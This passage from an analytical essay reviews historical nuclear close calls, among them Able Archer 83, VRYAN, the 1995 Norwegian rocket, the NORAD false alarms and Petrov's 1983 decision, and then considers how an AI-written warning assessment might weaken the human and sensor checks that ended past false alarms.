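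Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed a much longer list of 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded instead that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical, and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

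Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret the same behaviour. When an officer refuses to believe an alarm, Tertrais can point to a careful person doing his job. Lewis and colleagues see luck, because on several occasions the person who prevented a disaster did so by breaking protocol. It would help to know what an average officer would have done in his place. If the rules required him to check a second sensor, the safeguard was part of the system and would probably work again. If he had to disobey the rules, a great deal depended on who happened to be on duty. The evidence is seldom good enough to tell.

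### Able Archer 83

NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, when relations between the superpowers were very bad. Headquarters staff practised their procedures without moving troops. In the script, NATO was losing a conventional war in Europe and used nuclear weapons against fixed targets in Eastern Europe, then used them again when the first strikes failed to stop the enemy. According to the alarming version of events, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

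In *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of declassified records, Jones (2013) identified several features of NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise that could have looked suspicious. NATO tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved its commands to alternate war headquarters. In a related exercise just before Able Archer, 19,000 US soldiers flew to Europe under radio silence. But according to NATO's own summary, which Jones also published, Able Archer 83 involved less nuclear play than earlier years' exercises, and senior participants whom a NATO historian interviewed in 2006 did not remember a scare.

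The main official source for the alarming version is a secret review completed in February 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), an independent panel that advises the US president on intelligence. To prepare it, the board studied hundreds of documents and held over 75 interviews with officials from both the United States and Britain. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published it after a 12-year effort to obtain it.

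The board described a Soviet military reaction "unparalleled in scale". Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights and suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. It was less sure whether military leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, writing that they "may have been seriously concerned" but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It credited Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, with choosing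 not to raise the American alert level in response, a decision it called "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

US intelligence agencies had concluded the opposite in May 1984, judging that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles defends that earlier view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using records from Soviet and East European archives. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and wrote that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.

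Miles also notes that the Politburo, the party leadership whose involvement a pre-emptive strike required, held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt entirely with domestic matters. Miles adds that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would have been a very odd time to relax if Soviet commanders feared the exercise concealed an attack. By the board's dates, however, flights stayed suspended for another day, so at least one precaution may have outlasted the alert.

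Most claims that Moscow nearly struck first go back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not recall seeing one. Miles thinks the most likely explanation is that KGB officers passed on rumours about the exercise, which Gordievsky then misinterpreted.

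Some other evidence points to Soviet fear. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who informed for the CIA described his Soviet colleagues as obsessed with the parallel between 1983 and 1941, when Germany invaded without warning. Jones also warns against relying on Soviet officials who say they never heard of Able Archer, because Soviet analysts knew the whole series of manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy head of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer, but he called Autumn Forge and a related exercise the most dangerous ones. But in an interview that Miles quotes, he said that nobody considered war imminent.

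There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet units took unusual precautions during Able Archer, but it is still unclear how worried their commanders were. There is no good evidence that the Politburo considered striking first. Moving weapons closer to aircraft removed a barrier by shortening the time needed for an attack, but Soviet leaders were still far from deciding to attack. Able Archer was probably a modest near miss, and it could have become more serious if Perroots or somebody else had answered the Soviet precautions with an American alert.

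### VRYAN, a computer model for Soviet leaders

From 1981, Soviet intelligence services watched for signs of a Western surprise attack under a programme called RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". A CIA historian judged that the fears behind it were closer to genuine than to propaganda (CIA, 1997). The PFIAB review describes a computer model, VRYAN, whose extra letter stands for "surprise". VRYAN was an early case of an algorithm advising leaders on nuclear war, although it worked very differently from a language model.

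A special KGB unit ran the model to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the relative strength of the two sides. The model combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents abroad. It was supposed to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that the Soviet Union might consider a pre-emptive attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and describes it as a way to assess the risk of a US first strike. The score that the board reported measured relative power, and the risk of attack was inferred from it. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45% of American power.

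That score may have been roughly right. The KGB had concluded in 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and that conclusion was correct. The assumption that a much stronger United States would be likely to attack was more doubtful. If leaders relied on the model in this way, its fault was closer to a steady bias than to an erratic recommendation, and running it again would not have exposed the problem.

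The data fed into Soviet warning work were also a problem. RYaN's planners wanted agents to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, big blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to evacuate their collections. Most of these have innocent explanations. According to Gordievsky, KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The board described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. Such a cycle can occur without any computer error, because a model that weighs biased reports correctly will still produce a biased result.

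VRYAN's influence is disputed. Business Insider quotes the board's claim that the Soviets "were highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. The Warsaw Pact services did not finalise their list of 292 indicators until 1986. Wolf later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time", and Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously.

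The board and Miles may partly be describing different things. A model that compared national strength could have been running while the KGB was still designing a system to detect an attack from hundreds of indicators. If so, Miles's evidence weighs heavily against the claim that RYaN triggered an alarm during Able Archer, but less heavily against the claim that a low score added to the leaders' general unease. Neither Miles nor Jones and colleagues cite a Politburo decision based on the 45% score. The new details in the board's account probably came from Gordievsky, so they may not independently support his story.

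### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. It climbed about 930 miles. On Russian radar it looked much like a Trident missile from an American submarine, and the warning system classified it as nuclear-armed. Some Russian officers worried that a single missile could be meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

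In a surviving letter of 21 December 1994, Norway warned Russia and other countries to expect a launch between 15 January and 10 February, and gave the launch site and predicted landing zone. The head of the Russian General Staff complained afterwards that nobody had given a precise time. Lewis and colleagues say that the letter did provide this information, but by their own account the launch date depended on the weather, within a window of almost four weeks. They think the alarm most likely happened because the letter never reached the radar operators.

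Events in Moscow are harder to establish. In the usual account, President Yeltsin learned of the launch within minutes, received his nuclear briefcase and discussed the rocket's path by telephone with the head of the General Staff until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia. This account comes from interviews and later books, not from a published Russian log. Descriptions of the mood also differ. In 1998 a US senator spoke of "wild confusion" and a command system in combat mode, whereas the Russian arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov wrote that the warning system had worked properly and had simply mistaken one kind of rocket for another.

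If the usual account is right, this false alarm went further up the chain of command than any American one of the Cold War, none of which reached a president. That alone doesn't mean it came closer to nuclear war, since there was only one rocket, there was no political crisis, and further tracking soon showed that the rocket wasn't a threat. The Norwegian notice was not passed on properly and the rocket was misidentified at first, but continued radar tracking and Yeltsin's willingness to wait still worked as safeguards. The same mistake would have been much more dangerous during a war scare or with several rockets in the air.

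### The alleged launch order on Okinawa

The Okinawa story would be the closest of the three cases if it were true. In October 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Aaron Tovish based on the recollections of John Bordne, a former US Air Force airman. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, crews of nuclear cruise missiles on Okinawa received a coded order to launch, and the codes matched. The senior officer at his site, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because US forces were at DEFCON 2, not DEFCON 1, the level he expected for a launch, and because three of his four missiles were aimed at targets outside the Soviet Union. By Bordne's account, Bassett held off and questioned the order, and the officer who had sent it then told the crews to stand down.

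The story rests almost entirely on Bordne's word. Bassett died before it came out, and other veterans of the missile force disputed it in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. No published log or message confirms the order. Lewis and colleagues, whose report appeared the year before the story came out, do not list the incident. A false order of this kind should have left records in several places, so the lack of documents counts against the story, though perhaps not decisively, since the Air Force would have had good reason to keep such an episode secret.

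A story like this requires separate judgements about whether it happened and how close it came to a launch. Suppose a reader gives Bordne's account a 10% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is true, there was a 20% chance of a launch. The combined chance is 2%. A well-documented false alarm with several strong barriers left might have had a 0.1% chance of leading to a launch. On these invented figures, the doubtful story would add 20 times as much to an estimate of past danger, and a small change in how far the reader believes a single witness would greatly alter the total.

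### Problems with the evidence

Secrecy makes all such judgements harder. In 2008, researchers asked the US National Security Agency for records on the 1983 war scare. The agency said it had 81 relevant documents and withheld them all, but released a printout of a Wikipedia article. Perroots's letter about the scare helped prompt the board's review, and the National Security Archive sued in 2019 to obtain the letter, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

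The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that secrecy leaves any list of close calls incomplete and biased, and that the true number is presumably higher than the public one. A better list could therefore help set a lower bound on nuclear risk. This is reasonable as long as the listed cases are real, but false or exaggerated cases can make the list overstate the danger even while other incidents remain secret.

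Archives are also much more open in some countries than in others. Lewis and colleagues point out that Britain and the United States look accident-prone partly because they release more information, and that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea does not prove they are safe. The choice of archive also seems to affect conclusions about Able Archer. Miles observes that historians who use East European files generally find little alarm, while those who rely on Western files find a lot. He regards the eastern files as better evidence of Warsaw Pact thinking, and they probably are. But East German and Czechoslovak officers did not control Soviet nuclear weapons, and most KGB files remain closed.

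Memoirs and interviews fill some of the gaps, but they are risky sources. Gordievsky had reason to stress the value of his intelligence, and Akhromeyev, who accused him of lying to improve his standing in the West, had reason to defend the General Staff. Later writers cite one another until a single recollection looks like several sources. Some accounts also contain plain errors. Lewis and colleagues wrote that Margaret Thatcher took part in Able Archer, but Miles found no evidence of this, and her engagement diary shows a busy week of other meetings. Torigian (2021) begins *Article Review 1024*, his review of Miles, by noting that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate.

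The record also has a bias that no archive can remove, because people can only study the wars they survived. If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. Surviving historians would find no such war in their past whether its chance during the Cold War had been 1% or 50%. This bias is much weaker for smaller disasters, such as an accidental nuclear explosion or the loss of a single city, because historians elsewhere would have survived. The absence of any such disaster since 1945 is therefore better evidence of safety than the absence of an all-out war.

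## The computer false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between November 1979 and June 1980, faults in NORAD's computer system produced four false alarms of a mass Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system produced a false alarm of a small American missile attack. The American alarms are unusually well documented because the defense secretary's memos to President Carter, NORAD's chronology and the findings of two official inquiries are public. Most of what is known about the Soviet alarm comes from later interviews with one officer.

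Alarms on this scale were rare, although the command posts dealt with minor ones every day. In March 1978 Carter's national security adviser told him that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, about one every two and a half years, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them (Brzezinski 1978, in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*). By Hart and Goldwater's figures, the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in all of 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They held another 78 conferences over possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the next six months. Every routine conference began with a real sensor detection or a change to the sensors. Before June 1980 nobody counted the cases in which a computer or communications line generated false data, though NORAD officials guessed that there were two or three a year.

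### 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Accounts differ on the time. UPI (2019) gives it as 3 a.m., while Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts it shortly before 9. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one looked like a properly planned strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

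The main official account is a report to Carter by his defense secretary, Harold Brown, which the White House filed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and that the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received data straight from some of the sensors, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Brown said the officers settled the matter in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and says the test data ran for three of them.

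Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Forden, however, writes that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. Both could be right, because a warning need not change a crew's formal alert status, though a crew that has received one is a little closer to launching.

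The cause is still disputed. In the popular version, which Forden and Wright both give, somebody put a training tape into the wrong computer. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that a "test tape" had been transmitted outside NORAD headquarters by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the live display. Nobody could reproduce the error. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both were at fault.

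NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The following March, test data entered the live system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, somebody at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff recognised both errors at once, partly because a general was supervising each test and, on the second day, the command posts had an open telephone line.

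Sources disagree about which alarm produced the best-known anecdote. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called back to say 2,200, and called a third time to say it was a false alarm, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. He may have merged the two, so the story is not reliable evidence of how close either alarm came to reaching the president.

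The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Moscow had a point and complained of American "complacency" about false alerts.

### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

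The next fault occurred on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. Nobody convened a conference, but NORAD began to investigate. Six days later the fault returned for half an hour. Pavel Podvig, who writes the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, pieced together the sequence below from official accounts that do not always agree. Times are in Eastern Daylight Time.

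| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch (only Hart and Goldwater mention this call) |
| 02:27 | | SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
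| 02:29 | SAC: clear | SAC told the crews, probably at this point, to stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 ICBMs, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD judged the data false |
| 02:49 | | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference |
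| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ended |
| 02:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

The displays were contradictory almost from the start. SAC's showed 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the northern radars, but the satellites, which should have seen them first, had reported nothing. By 02:40, any submarine-launched missiles really in flight at 02:25 would have landed. Officers at the Pentagon also saw displays indicating that 220 ICBMs had already struck the United States, which they could tell was untrue.

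Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, adds that sensor reports appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers could see from the beginning that the reports were missing.

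The threat assessment conference is hard to explain because it began nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false, according to NORAD's own chronology (*3/6 June False Indications*, National Security Archive). Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. He asks why the officers could not have ended the matter before even the first conference, given that a higher-level one would set off new precautions.

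Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the conference had convened, and it stayed in the air for several hours after the alarm was over. In Washington, the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off in response to the first display. By then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer held the aircraft there, according to a fact sheet that Carter read two days later (National Security Archive). Newspapers also reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert, but the fact sheet does not mention this.

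### The second June alarm and the faulty chip

To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration and waited for the error to recur, which it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate centre's 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD reported no attack after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

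The White House's official record of that evening, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), confirms that the alarm never led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, mistakenly lists one.

SAC's second reaction is more troubling than its first, because by then everybody knew that the system was producing false numbers. Engineers had added software to catch a repeat of the error, but it did not identify the error immediately. Brown (1980) explained the reasoning behind SAC's procedure to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s, some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air. Once they were all on the ground, SAC had to raise their alert status on any warning of missiles, however unlikely, or risk losing them. The policy accepted unnecessary engine starts to avoid the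 more expensive and dangerous routine of keeping bombers in the air.

Investigators traced all three alarms to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To prove that the lines were open, NORAD sent a constant stream of filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. That fault could produce numbers such as 2, 200 and 2,020, but not the 6 that appeared on 6 June or the 9,000 of 28 May, so the explanation is incomplete, as Podvig points out. Brown later told Carter that testers could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

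The chip sat beyond the point where NORAD's own screens got their data, so NORAD saw nothing unusual. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to everybody else. The chip's position was lucky in one respect, because an officer who telephoned NORAD in June 1980 reached somebody whose screen showed no attack. In November 1979, the false attack had appeared on NORAD's screens as well.

### What the official inquiries concluded

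Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. GAO thought that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", but it did not describe how such a crisis would have developed. Its report was mainly about how NORAD managed and bought its computers. More evidence supports the senators' judgement about the risk of war.

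On 7 June Brown told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, that he considered the situation "very serious", and that the Pentagon should make its repairs with as little publicity as possible. Six days later he suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The two statements are compatible because he trusted the officers much more than the computers, but the proposed public statement did not mention how much depended on the officers.

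NORAD changed the filler messages so that they no longer resembled warnings, and installed a display of everything it sent out. It also added a check that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. GAO blamed the alarms on poor procedures and too few checks of this kind. It expected the repairs and a new $16 million test centre, separate from the live computers, to prevent similar failures, but Hart and Goldwater expected other false alerts to follow. In March 1982, a newspaper held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that a congressional committee had found the computers' weaknesses still uncorrected.

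The senators also worried about the opposite error. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data, since there had been "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the June warnings were wrong. Officers' skepticism is a less useful safeguard if they come to doubt every warning, and Brown, too, wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

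### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported several missiles rising from American launch sites. Forden explains that these satellites, called Oko ("eye"), were aimed at the edge of the Earth so that a missile would stand out against the blackness of space. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket flames.

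Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, decided that the alarm was false. His instructors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, but the system was showing only five missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said afterwards. Forden adds that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war based on a new and unusual system.

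A launch would not necessarily have followed if Petrov had believed his screen, although popular accounts often imply otherwise by calling him the man who saved the world. He controlled no missiles and could not order a launch. He supervised one source of warning, and his job was to judge its reports and inform his superiors. The General Staff and the political leadership would still have had to decide how to respond, and the Soviet ground radars, which could have detected missiles later in their flight, would have found nothing.

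When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's UN mission stated that neither superpower would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the American practice of checking satellites against radar. It is less informative about what frightened leaders would have done with a confirmed warning and a few minutes to act.

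Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. In Forden's version, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. In others, he telephoned them and reported a malfunction, which would have left them free to disagree. Petrov's account of his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, and no Soviet log has been published to check it against. His former commander, Yuri Votintsev, also described the alarm in the 1990s, so there is little doubt that it happened. Podvig says only that the story is "a bit more complicated" than the usual version.

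Petrov probably stopped a real danger early. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, relations with the United States were very bad, and an officer who endorsed the warning would have sent alarming news to people inclined to believe it. Several barriers to a launch still remained above him. Forden thinks the outcome might have been different if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles, because Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt.

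### What stopped each alarm

| Possible check | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Decisive: satellites and radars showed no attack | Decisive: satellites and radars showed no attack | Not yet available to Petrov; radars could have helped later |
| Implausible numbers | No help: the attack looked realistic | Strong help: the numbers jumped about and differed between posts | Strong help: five missiles were too few |
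| Political calm | Some help: relations were poor, but there was no military crisis | Little help: relations were worse after the invasion of Afghanistan | None |
| Spare minutes | Enough: six to eight minutes to settle | Enough: NORAD's first denial came within about three minutes on 3 June | Enough for Petrov to judge, probably not for radar confirmation first |
| One person's judgement | Not decisive: officers at several posts saw the anomalies | Not decisive: every post reached the same conclusion | Important, though others would have had to act on a warning |

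Wright partly attributes the officers' scepticism to the low political tension of 1979. Low tension can't have been essential, because the June 1980 alarms ended in much the same way after relations had deteriorated. But none of the American alarms came during a military confrontation. The Future of Life Institute quotes William Perry, a former defense secretary, asking what might have happened if these faults had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis or a war in the Middle East.

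### Replacing the numbers with an AI assessment

The warnings of June 1980 were very unconvincing, but they still led bomber crews to start their engines twice. To judge Podvig's comparison with an AI assessment, suppose that at 02:25 SAC's screen had shown a clear paragraph reporting that Soviet submarines had fired 40 missiles at bomber bases and command centres, that interference had probably blinded the satellites, and that the bombers should take off immediately.

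Officers could no longer recognize the error from the number of missiles reported. Forty missiles aimed at sensible targets would be believable, unlike a count that jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020. Petrov's rule about five missiles would not help either, and an AI planner trained on military writing would probably have learned the same rule. If it reported only five, it might explain that they were meant to disable the command system before a larger attack. Russian officers explained the single Norwegian rocket in a similar way in 1995.

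In June 1980 the faulty chip sent different numbers to each post, and this disagreement was one of the clearest signs of a malfunction. That sign might also disappear if an AI assessment were written once and sent to every post. Officers comparing screens over the telephone could mistake four copies of the same error for independent confirmation. If each post ran the model separately, differences between runs might expose the problem, but officers might also treat them as ordinary differences of opinion.

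A call to NORAD might not settle the matter either, for the reason Podvig gives. If the staff there did not know how the system had reached its conclusion, they would have to check it against the evidence themselves, which would take longer for a page of argument than for a number.

Extra minutes would still be valuable, and a calm political situation would still be a reason for doubt. Waiting long enough would expose any false report of missiles in flight, because nothing would land, but a leader who wants to launch under attack would have to decide before then. During a crisis, the system might also cite the adversary's recent threats and troop movements as evidence for its conclusion, and those might be real.

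### When sensor data would still settle the matter

The obvious reply is that the raw sensor data would still contradict the AI, and the history gives this considerable support. The false attack that appeared on NORAD's own screens in November 1979 was realistic, and the staff there did not immediately recognise it as false. Officers still found the contradiction within a minute by checking the satellites and radars. A fluent AI assessment would be more persuasive than that display in some ways, but it could not make a satellite detect heat from a missile that did not exist.

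The reply works only if people can see the sensor data without going through the AI, as officers could in 1979 and 1980. If one program both combined the data and wrote the assessment, a single fault could affect both. Keeping the direct feeds would prevent this, as long as officers had the time and training to read them.

The sensors must also be right. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that in the rocket-body alarm of 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon considered convening a type of conference that would have brought in Brown and Brzezinski. In 1983 the error came from the Soviet satellite itself. In such cases, raw data from the faulty sensor would support a mistaken AI assessment, and only a different kind of sensor could expose the mistake.

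A real but harmless launch could cause similar trouble. After the Soviet training launch of March 1980, Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought that the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. The Soviet Union was then testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. A rough calculation shows how often an AI error might coincide with a genuine detection. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held a conference over a possible threat about once every 3.7 days. If such detections occur at random, the chance that one would begin during a 33-minute false alarm like that of 3 June is about 0.6%, or 1 in 160. If routine conferences are included, the chance rises to about 15%. Most of those involved nothing that looked like an attack on North America, but a model strongly biased towards finding supporting evidence could often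 have cited something from them. In a crisis, with both sides moving forces and perhaps testing missiles as a signal, such a coincidence would be more likely.

Finally, the reply applies only to claims that sensors can test. If an AI planner wrongly reports that missiles are in the air, satellites and radars can show the error. If it predicts that the adversary will attack within the hour and recommends striking first, they cannot test the prediction, because no missiles would be visible yet even if it were right. The same is true of advice that a blockade will not provoke retaliation, or that an enemy exercise is cover for an invasion. The safeguards that ended the American false alarms were designed to detect missiles, so they offer little protection against bad advice about intentions.

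In June 1980, contradictory sensor data kept the officers from believing in the attack, but the engines started and an aircraft took off anyway. Podvig attributes this to procedures that assumed the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and to officers following their checklists when they had good reason to stop. He doubts that it matters much whether the technology is old-fashioned or AI, and thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it are more important. One change he suggests is to give officers a checklist option for a display they do not trust and cannot explain. The officers in June 1980 had no such option and apparently did not feel free to invent one.

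## Inadvertent escalation: how an unintended act is answered

A false alarm can prompt a real military reaction, which the adversary may see. If Soviet intelligence had noticed American bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980, its analysts could not have known that a faulty chip had caused the alarm. They would have had to guess what the Americans were preparing to do, and the Soviet response would have depended on that guess.

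Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses a RAND Corporation definition of escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The two sides need not agree on where the thresholds are. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that its adversary will see the act as crossing a threshold.

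| Kind of escalation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain something | A country that is losing a war fires one nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire |
| Inadvertent | A state acts on purpose but does not expect the adversary to see a threshold crossed | A country bombs a radar to protect its aircraft, and the adversary concludes that a nuclear strike is coming |
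| Accidental | Something happens that nobody intended | A navigation error takes a military aircraft across a border |
| Unauthorised | Someone acts without permission | A submarine captain fires a nuclear weapon against orders |

Johnson warns that these categories overlap. Suppose hackers from a third country attack a state's NC3 and disguise the attack as the work of its main rival. If the state raises its alert level because it expects a nuclear strike, its reaction is deliberate but based on a mistake. The same is true of a leader who launches because of a false alarm. The distinctions still matter when choosing a remedy, because launch codes do not help against inadvertent escalation, in which everyone may be following valid orders.

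Inadvertent escalation is an old worry. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether mobilisation plans caused European states to "sleepwalk" into the First World War, as the Washington research institute CNAS (2024) notes.

### How a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces

Posen (1992) argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* that conventional fighting could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if nothing malfunctioned and neither side wanted a nuclear war. The main danger is a conventional attack that damages the other side's nuclear forces or seems about to. Armed forces have good conventional reasons to attack radars, airfields, command posts and submarines, but some of these also serve the nuclear forces. An American commander hunting Soviet attack submarines during a Cold War conflict could have sunk a submarine that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would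 then have had to decide whether the loss was incidental or the start of an attempt to disarm them.

China is a current example of the problem. In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could also damage its nuclear command and "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures". Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* points out that the unnamed attacker in that passage is the United States, and that no guidance for American war planners followed.

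Johnson takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen: offensive military doctrine, the security dilemma and the fog of war. An offensive doctrine makes early attacks on radars and command posts more likely. The security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less safe. Because many weapons can be used for both attack and defence, each side has reason to assume the worst. Johnson adds that a threatened state may respond aggressively, and that the other side may see this as unprovoked hostility because it doesn't realise that its own actions caused it.

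The fog of war is the confusion that comes from gathering, interpreting and passing on information during a conflict. To control escalation, leaders need to know what the adversary has done, what it intended and how it interprets their own actions. In a fast-moving war, their information about all three may be out of date, and the commander who carried out an attack may not know what else the target was used for.

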